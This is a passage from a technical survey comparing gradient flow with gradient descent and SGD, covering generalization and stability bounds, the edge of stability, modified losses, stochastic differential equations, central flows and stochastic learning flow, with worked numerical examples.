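With d = 1,000, n = 2,000, τ² = 1, a target of unit norm and a start at zero, the empirical flow's squared error, summed over directions, falls from 1 to about 0.42 at t = 1.3. It then rises back to 1.0, so the fully trained model is no better than one that always outputs zero. The population flow's error is 0.07 at t = 1.3. A single pass of online SGD with the best step-size schedule reaches 0.45, nearly as good as stopping the empirical flow at the best time.

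With 100,000 samples, or 100 per parameter, the empirical flow ends at 0.0101 and one pass of online SGD ends at about 0.0104, so the number of passes hardly matters. The stopping time matters a great deal when there are two samples per parameter.

More passes can hurt even when the population loss is convex. On such problems, one pass of SGD over n samples brings the excess loss down to order 1/√n. In *SGD*, Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021) construct a convex problem on which gradient descent on the training loss can't do better than about n^(−5/12), whatever its step size and number of steps. Ignoring constants, a million samples give an excess loss of 0.001 for the single pass and 0.003 for gradient descent. They also describe a multi-pass version of SGD that does at least as well as one pass in the worst case and much better on some problems.

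### How long the two flows stay together

For a general loss, the distance between the empirical and population flows depends on how far apart their gradients are and on the curvature. Li and Giessing (2026), in *Statistical Inference on Gradient Flows*, start from the bound

gap(t) ≤ ∫₀^t exp(−λ(t − s))·G(s) ds,

where G(s) is the distance between the two gradients at the population flow's position at time s, and λ is a lower bound on the curvature of the empirical loss. In a fixed dimension, G is of order 1/√n. If λ is positive, the gap stays of order 1/√n forever. If λ is zero, it grows at most linearly, so the flows stay close for a time well below √n. If λ is negative, the guarantee lasts only for a time of order log n. With λ = −1 and G = 0.001, for example, the bound reaches 1 at t = 6.9.

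Li and Giessing then show that the pessimistic case can often be avoided. If the population flow converges exponentially to a point where the curvature is positive in every direction, negative curvature can amplify errors only for a limited time, after which they shrink. Under further smoothness conditions, √n times the gap tends to a Gaussian process uniformly over all times, so for large n the population flow remains a good approximation after any number of passes. The result requires the dimension to stay fixed while n grows, so the number of samples per parameter must go to infinity.

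In high dimension, the plateau of a single-index model increases the number of samples needed to track population gradient flow closely. The empirical gradient on n samples has a persistent error of about s/√n along θ\*, where s² is the variance of a single-sample gradient in that direction, as in the fresh-sample analysis. Over a search of length T, this error shifts the overlap by about sT/√n, which is below the initial overlap of 1/√d only if n exceeds s²dT². Online SGD needs the same number of samples, of order d^(k−1) for information exponent k ≥ 3.

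Yet training on h₃ can succeed with about d samples when it reuses them. Between d and d² samples, it therefore succeeds by leaving the population flow's path. The theorems on reuse cover finite steps, but Dandi and colleagues expect flow on the empirical loss to learn the same directions. Under the population flow, the neurons' inputs stay Gaussian, with a distribution fixed by a few overlaps. Under the empirical flow, the inputs also come to depend on the training samples' labels, so the overlaps alone no longer determine how the flow continues.

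A guarantee on new data doesn't require the flows to stay together. It can instead rely on stability, which means that replacing one training sample changes the result very little. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, consider losses whose gradient has length at most L and whose curvature is at most β. After time t, two empirical flows whose training sets differ in one sample are at most this far apart:

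- 2L/(γn) if the training loss has curvature of at least γ > 0,
- 2Lt/n if it is convex, and
- 2L(exp(βt) − 1)/(βn) in general.

Multiplying these bounds by L gives bounds on the expected difference between population and training loss, with no explicit dependence on the number of parameters. For L = β = 1 and 50,000 samples, the bound for convex losses is only 0.004 at t = 100, while the general bound exceeds 1 after t ≈ 10.

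To avoid the exponential, Chen and colleagues combine stability with a measure of how many different functions the flow can reach. The main term of their bound depends on the size of the training gradients along the path, so it can be computed from the training run. This term correlated well with the difference between test and training loss for a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained by SGD on the CIFAR-10 images.

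### Separate time scales for learning and overfitting

In a wide two-layer network, overfitting can start long after the network has learned the hidden direction, even with fewer samples than parameters. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyses gradient flow on the empirical loss for N neurons with mean-field scaling and a single-index target with noisy labels. The number of samples is n = αNd with α fixed, for instance at 0.3. All output weights start equal and stay equal, with common value a(t).

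They find three stages:

- Up to a flow time of order one, the network follows the mean-field population flow. It learns the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together.
- Between times of order one and order N, the output weights grow slowly. The training error falls a little, and the test error stays roughly constant.
- From times of order N on, the network fits the noise. The training error goes to zero, the test error rises to that of a kernel method, and the overlap with the hidden direction shrinks to order 1/√N.

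Overfitting is delayed because the output weights must first grow large enough to fit the noise. A 1996 theorem of Peter Bartlett implies that a network of this kind can fit noise of standard deviation τ only if its average output weight is at least a constant times τ√(αN). With N = 1,000, α = 0.3, τ = 0.3 and the constant set to one, this minimum is about 5.2. In the mean-field limit the output weights settle at a value of order one, and the correction for finite width makes them drift upwards at a speed of order 1/N. At a fixed ratio of samples to parameters, larger networks therefore start to overfit later. If the output weights instead start at order √N, as in the kernel regime, the network learns only the linear part of the target before it begins to fit noise.

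The network loses the hidden direction here for a different reason than in the unlearning that Imai and colleagues found under the population flow. If the activation function equals the link function and has a linear part, the population flow converges to the correct solution and stays there, but the flow on a fixed training set later moves away from it. This happens because fitting the noise requires large output weights, and with large output weights a small overlap with the hidden direction is enough to represent the signal.

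Most of this analysis uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that tracks how the weights at one time correlate with those at earlier times. Montanari and Urbani also replace the errors on individual samples with Gaussian random functions, an approximation they don't justify rigorously. In simulations with d = 200, SGD on actual networks matched the predicted errors and output weights well. Their rigorous results are weaker. They prove that, with bounded activations, the difference between test and training error stays small up to times well below N^(1/4), and the network follows the population flow up to a time equal to a constant times (log N)^(1/3). For a million neurons, N^(1/4) is about 32 and (log N)^(1/3) is about 2.4.

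The step size determines how many passes these flow times correspond to. If single-sample SGD takes steps of size c/d in mean-field time, a flow time of order one uses on the order of d/c samples, or about 1/(cαN) of the training set. With N = 1,000, α = 0.3 and c = 1, the network learns the hidden direction within roughly 1/300 of the first pass. A flow time of order N corresponds to on the order of 1/c passes. Overfitting can begin after a few passes at the largest stable step sizes, and smaller steps require proportionally more passes.

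## Ordinary networks trained with large steps

Most of the theorems so far assume steps that are small relative to the curvature of the loss. In practice, people train networks with larger steps, and gradient descent then leaves the path of the flow even without gradient noise.

### Curvature and step size

For the loss ½λu² of a single parameter u, a gradient step of size η multiplies u by 1 − ηλ, while the flow multiplies it by exp(−ηλ) over the same time. The two factors are close when ηλ is small. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step jumps over the minimum and changes the sign of u, which never happens under the flow, but |u| still shrinks. When ηλ is above 2, |u| grows. At ηλ = 2.1, 100 steps make it about 14,000 times larger.

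With many parameters, the same calculation applies along every eigenvector of the Hessian. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is therefore stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η. In high dimension, noise can make the limit for SGD much lower, as in linear regression. A network's loss isn't quadratic, so its sharpness can change during training.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient on the whole training set. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. As long as the sharpness was below 2/η, it rose almost continually. They call this rise progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200, and the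 parameters began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, as they would on a quadratic. After about 215 steps, the oscillation was large enough to make the training loss jump. But training didn't diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 and the loss kept falling over long stretches, though not at every step.

The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks, in deep linear networks and in a transformer trained on text. Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with cross-entropy loss it usually drops at the end of training. Nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises, but the step size determines where it stops. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off at the new limit.

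In many of these networks, though not in the transformer or the deep linear network, gradient descent stays close to the flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η. Using steps small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η throughout training would be very slow. Under the flow, the sharpness of VGG, a standard image classifier, rises from 6.3 to 2,227.6, and training finishes at t = 14.91. Gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 to remain stable, and hence at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, it finishes in 329 steps. These cover a flow time of 53, and the stability limit on the sharpness is only 12.5, so gradient descent reaches its solution by a very different path.

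All these experiments concern the empirical loss. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that under SGD the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, but that larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Schmid and Murray cite later measurements by Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) in which the sharpness hovers below 2/η. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Liao and colleagues that derives the size of the gap between the sharpness and 2/η from gradient noise.

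### Why training doesn't diverge

A loss with two parameters shows how the sharpness can stop at 2/η:

L(u, s) = ½su² − cs, with s and c positive.

Here s is the curvature in the direction of u, and the second term makes it increase. Under the flow, u goes to zero and s then grows at speed c forever. Gradient descent multiplies u by 1 − ηs and adds η(c − ½u²) to s. Once s exceeds 2/η, u oscillates with growing size, and the curvature falls once u² exceeds 2c. The two effects balance at s = 2/η and u² = 2c. For example, with η = 0.01 and c = ½, u alternates between 1 and −1 while s stays at 200. From other starting points, s and u keep overshooting this balance, so the curvature rises slowly and falls quickly, as it does in real networks.

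A Taylor expansion gives the same mechanism for a general loss. Let S be the sharpness, v the top eigenvector and θ̄ the centre of the oscillation. At a displacement x along v, the gradient is

∇L(θ̄ + xv) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSv + ½x²∇S(θ̄).

The middle term changes sign with x and drives the oscillation. The last term has the same sign for positive and negative x, so every step also moves towards lower sharpness. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) credits this explanation to a 2023 paper by Damian, Nichani and Lee. The explanation applies to any sufficiently smooth loss, including the population loss.

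*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete proof, for a simple function, that gradient descent from a large region of starting points ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. In other simple non-convex problems, such as matrix factorisation, the final sharpness is often further below 2/η.

### Modifying the loss

The oldest way to repair the flow is to change the loss so that the flow's path passes closer to the gradient steps. Over a time η, the flow differs from a gradient step by the discretisation error ½η²H∇L, where H is the Hessian. To cancel this error, one subtracts ½ηH∇L from the flow's velocity. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², this amounts to running the flow on

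L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) proves that adding a term that penalises large gradients to the flow's loss reduces the error per step from order η² to order η³. Finite steps can therefore favour different minima from those the unmodified flow finds.

Gradient descent can end at a flatter minimum than gradient flow, even when training stays stable. For example, the loss L = ½(ab − 1)² has minima along the curve ab = 1, where the sharpness is a² + b². The flow keeps a² − b² constant, whereas each gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². Starting from a = 3 and b = 0, the flow ends at a minimum with sharpness 9.2. Gradient descent with η = 0.2 ends at one with sharpness 8.4, although the sharpness stays below the stability limit of 2/η = 10 throughout.

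On a quadratic, one can compare the factors directly:

| ηλ | Gradient step | Flow on L | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 2.1 | −1.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Adding further correction terms makes the match exact for ηλ < 1, but the series diverges for larger values. At ηλ = 2.1, gradient descent diverges, but the correction makes the flow converge faster. Barrett and Dherin therefore limit their theory to moderate step sizes. They also note that within this range the modified loss doesn't help gradient descent escape local minima, since every local minimum of L is also a local minimum of the modified loss. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) adds that the derivation assumes the gradient is analytic near the current parameters,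 which excludes points where a ReLU has a kink.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested a convolutional network with η = 0.01. Before the edge of stability, the flow on the modified loss followed training more closely than the plain flow, though the plain flow was already accurate. At the edge, both flows failed. Adding the penalty explicitly during training can improve accuracy on new data, but this isn't clean evidence for the theory, because the penalty also changes the stability limit. On a quadratic, adding (η/4)‖∇L‖² lowers the limit from 2/η to 1.24/η.

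*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a penalty for SGD on the squared gradient of each batch. This result describes the path within a single step, given the batch. With a fresh batch, the average step from θ is exactly −η∇L(θ), which contains no such penalty. So although the squared batch gradient averages to ‖∇L‖² plus the variance of the noise, the result does not imply that online SGD avoids regions with noisy gradients.

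### Stochastic differential equations

Another approach is to add the noise to the flow. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, approximate SGD on the empirical or the population loss by

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √η·V(θ)^(1/2) dB,

where V is the covariance matrix of the gradient noise and B is Brownian motion. Over a time η, the change in θ has the same mean and covariance as one step of SGD, to leading order. The random samples and the Brownian motion are unrelated, so comparing individual paths would be meaningless. The theory instead compares averages. For any sufficiently smooth function q that grows at most polynomially, the mean of q(θ) under SGD and under the equation differ by at most Cη at every step up to a fixed flow time.

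*Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (2022) lists the conditions for a 2017 version of this theorem. The sample gradients must have bounded curvature, grow at most linearly and have enough derivatives. The constant C can depend on the dimension and the time horizon. The plain flow satisfies a bound of the same form, because the noise changes the mean of q by only order η² per step. So the theorem doesn't show that the stochastic equation predicts averages more accurately than the flow, although only the stochastic equation describes how runs spread out.

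Even this spread is wrong when steps are large. On the loss ½λu², with gradient noise of constant variance s², the long-run variance of u is

- ηs²/(2λ) under the stochastic equation, and
- ηs²/(λ(2 − ηλ)) under SGD.

At ηλ = 1 the true variance is twice what the stochastic equation predicts, and at ηλ = 2 the true variance is infinite, although the equation is stable at every step size.

*Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent* (Lugosi and Nualart, 2024) proves that solutions of the stochastic equation converge on the population loss of deep linear networks, under conditions on the starting weights, if the noise vanishes at the minimum and the step size η is small enough. But the paper's general conditions limit η only through the noise, so they allow any η when there is no noise. Gradient descent on a quadratic with curvature λ diverges when η exceeds 2/λ, even without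 noise, so the theorem can't guarantee that SGD converges with large steps.

### Testing the stochastic equation

Simulating the stochastic equation directly is expensive, because every small time step requires the full gradient and the noise covariance. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a cheaper test. They divide the step size by a number l and, at every step, combine the gradients of two independent batches with weights

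(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2.

The weights sum to 1 and their squares sum to l, so the mean gradient is unchanged and the noise variance is l times larger. The method is ordinary SGD when l = 1 and approaches the stochastic equation as l grows. If training results stay the same as l increases, the stochastic equation can describe them.

In standard settings on CIFAR-10, test accuracy stayed the same. Replacing the gradient noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance also made little difference, and accuracy was about 89% in both cases. These runs sampled from a fixed training set, so the underlying flow is gradient flow on the empirical loss. Training methods can also reach similar accuracy by different paths. According to Schmid and Murray, Andreyev and Beneventano found that stochastic surrogates of SGD don't stabilise at the sharpness where SGD does.

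The stochastic equation can fail when the noise is weak. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. A step of SGD then increases ‖θ‖² by η²(‖∇L‖² + tr V) on average, while the stochastic equation increases it by only η²·tr V in the same time. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step and eventually balances this growth, so the two equilibrium values of ‖θ‖ agree only if ‖∇L‖² is small compared with tr V. Li, Malladi and Arora turn this into a testable condition and use it to explain why the common rule of raising the step size in proportion to the batch size fails for very large batches. The rule keeps η·tr V constant but makes the noise weaker relative to the gradient.

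*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) extends the test to optimisers such as Adam. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) compares large-step SGD with a stochastic equation simulated at a tenth of the step size, and finds qualitative agreement in the losses and in the sparsity of the learned features. This is a weaker test because it fits a noise constant to the SGD run in each setting.

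### Central flows

With full batches the noise disappears, and the stochastic equation reduces to the plain flow, which fails at the edge of stability. Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore average over the oscillations instead. If the displacement x along the top eigenvector has mean zero and variance σ², the average of the expanded gradient is ∇L + ½σ²∇S. The central flow follows this average:

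dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − ½σ²∇S(θ).

While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and this is the ordinary flow. At the edge, σ² takes the value that stops the sharpness from rising further,

σ² = −2∇S·∇L/‖∇S‖².

In the two-parameter example this gives 2c, the correct value of u². The central flow thus removes the part of the gradient step that would increase the sharpness. Its loss never increases, but falls more slowly than under the plain flow. Gradient descent's loss is higher than the central flow's by about σ²/η on average, because the parameters oscillate around the central flow's path. When several eigenvalues reach 2/η, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

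In experiments with six architectures, the central flow stayed much closer to gradient descent than the plain flow did. In one run with a small vision transformer and η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second eigenvalue reached 200 after about 3,600. The central flow stayed close to gradient descent throughout the run. It also predicted the size of the oscillations in each direction.

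These tests used the empirical loss on at most 1,000 images or number sequences, because computing the central flow requires third derivatives of the loss. The derivation isn't rigorous, and the match gets worse with very large steps, with ReLU activations and after large spikes in the loss. The derivation also assumes full batches, and it isn't clear that SGD with random batches oscillates around any deterministic path.

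### Equations for the mean and covariance

Schmid and Murray combine finite steps and batch noise in what they call stochastic learning flow. Imagine many SGD runs from the same starting point, each with its own random batches. Let μ be the mean of their parameters at time t and C the covariance matrix. To first order in η, these obey

Dμ = −∇L(μ) − ½∇Tr(CH),

DC = −(HC + CH) + η·E[H_B C H_B] + ηV_B + further noise terms.

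H_B is the Hessian of the loss on one batch, H is its mean, and V_B is the covariance of the batch gradient. The gradient of Tr(CH) is taken with C fixed. The further terms involve third derivatives of the batch loss. D is d/dt + (η/2)d²/dt², because the change over one step, divided by η, is the first derivative plus η/2 times the second derivative, up to smaller terms.

The equation for μ contains an extra term because the average gradient over a cloud of points differs from the gradient at its centre. The mean descends the effective loss

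L + ½Tr(CH),

which favours regions of low curvature, more strongly the further the runs have spread. The penalty in the central flow is the special case in which all the spread lies along the top eigenvector.

The equation for C follows from a single step. On a quadratic loss, a step multiplies a run's deviation from the mean by I − ηH_B, where I is the identity matrix, and adds noise. Squaring the result and averaging over batches gives the right-hand side of the equation. For full batches and a single direction with curvature λ it becomes

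DC = λ(ηλ − 2)C,

so the variance grows when λ is negative, as it would under the flow, and when λ exceeds 2/η. The ordinary stochastic differential equation lacks the part ηλ²C that causes the instability above 2/η. With constant gradient noise, stochastic learning flow also gives the exact long-run variance of SGD, ηs²/(λ(2 − ηλ)).

For full-batch training, the equations have a stationary point at the edge of stability. Progressive sharpening raises λ, the variance grows once λ passes 2/η, and the extra term in the effective loss then pushes λ back down. Up to a small correction, the stationary variance is the σ² of the central flow. Cohen, Damian and colleagues had to impose the condition that the sharpness stops at 2/η, but here that condition follows from the equation for C.

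### How batch noise lowers the limit

If the curvature varies from batch to batch, the variance starts to grow at a lower average curvature. Suppose the curvature on single samples has mean λ and variance κλ² in some direction. A step on a batch of B samples multiplies the mean squared deviation in that direction by

1 − 2ηλ + (1 + κ/B)η²λ²,

which is below one only if λ < 2/(η(1 + κ/B)). Schmid and Murray also derive a small correction from the third derivatives.

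They tested this limit using the empirical loss of a tanh network with 545 parameters and 200 fixed training examples. With η = 0.1, the full-batch limit is 20. At 34 points along a full-batch run, they made pairs of copies of the network, moved the two copies slightly in opposite directions along the top eigenvector, and applied one SGD step with the same batch to both. The measured limits were lower for smaller batches, as predicted, and the third-derivative correction changed the prediction by less than 1%.

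The formula treats each direction separately, which fails in high dimension. For linear regression with d standard Gaussian inputs and single-sample steps, κ = 2 in every direction, so the formula gives a limit of η = 2/3 for every d. The true limit is 2/(d + 2), which the full equation for C gives because it includes the coupling between directions.

### Tests on two networks

The first test used a deep linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, for eight parameters in total. Each step drew a fresh batch, so the experiment concerns the population loss. The target matrix had singular values 2.5 and 1, which the network learns one after the other as it passes two saddle points. Schmid and Murray compared 800 SGD runs from one starting point with both theories, up to flow time 8. The run they describe in most detail used step size 0.15 and batch size 16, so it took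 53 steps and about 850 samples. The sharpness at the solution is 2 × 2.5 = 5, so ηλ reaches 0.75 there. Training is still stable at that value, but the finite step size matters.

With small steps or large batches, both theories predicted the average loss well. As the steps grew or the batches shrank, stochastic learning flow became much more accurate than gradient flow, and only stochastic learning flow still predicted the direction of the average update. The variance grew near each saddle, where negative curvature drives runs apart, and then shrank. The theory predicted the timing of these peaks correctly but overestimated their height for small batches. The measured averages exclude the 1% of runs with the highest loss, so rare, extreme runs affect the comparison less.

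The second test used the empirical loss. A network with 24 hidden neurons and 4,753 parameters learned to distinguish zeros from ones in 10,000 images from the MNIST set of handwritten digits. Each step used a batch drawn at random from these images, and the step size was 0.133. All 256 runs started from the same partly trained network and lasted 200 steps, which corresponds to a flow time of about 27.

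The predicted mean parameters matched the measured ones to within the sampling error. Setting C to zero in the equation for μ increased the error by 4%, 8% and 13% at three batch sizes, with the largest increase at the smallest of the three, 256. Including C therefore gives a modest gain over the equation without it, which is already a slightly improved version of gradient flow because it contains the second-derivative term. The variance is a more demanding test, because gradient flow from a single starting point predicts zero variance. For batches of 256 or more, the theory predicted the total variance to within 10%, while the variance ranged over two orders of magnitude.

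### Where a mean and a covariance are not enough

The equations use only the mean and covariance of the distribution of runs, as if it were Gaussian. In both networks, the errors grew as the distribution became less Gaussian. For the digit classifier, the losses of different runs developed heavy tails at small batch sizes, meaning that a few runs had far higher losses than the rest. At a batch size of 32, some runs diverged.

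An instability in the covariance doesn't imply that most runs diverge. In linear regression with one standard Gaussian input x and no label noise, a step on a single sample multiplies the error by 1 − ηx². At η = 1, the mean square of this factor is 2, so the mean squared error doubles at every step. But the mean logarithm of the factor's absolute value is about −0.42, so in a typical run the error shrinks by about a third per step. After 20 steps, the mean squared error has grown about a millionfold, while the error of a typical run has shrunk to about 0.0002 of its initial size. The mean is large because a few runs drew unusually large inputs.

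A mean and a covariance also can't describe runs that settle in different minima. In a one-dimensional example, Schmid and Murray let 10,000 runs descend towards a sharp local minimum. With η = 0.01 the runs stayed there, and with η = 0.1 they escaped to a wider and lower one. The theory correctly located the instability that caused the escape. But its predicted variance diverged during the escape, and Schmid and Murray had to restart the equations three steps later from the simulated mean and variance.

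Nobody has tested the equations on large networks, because the number of entries in C is the square of the number of parameters. For the digit classifier, C already has about 23 million entries.
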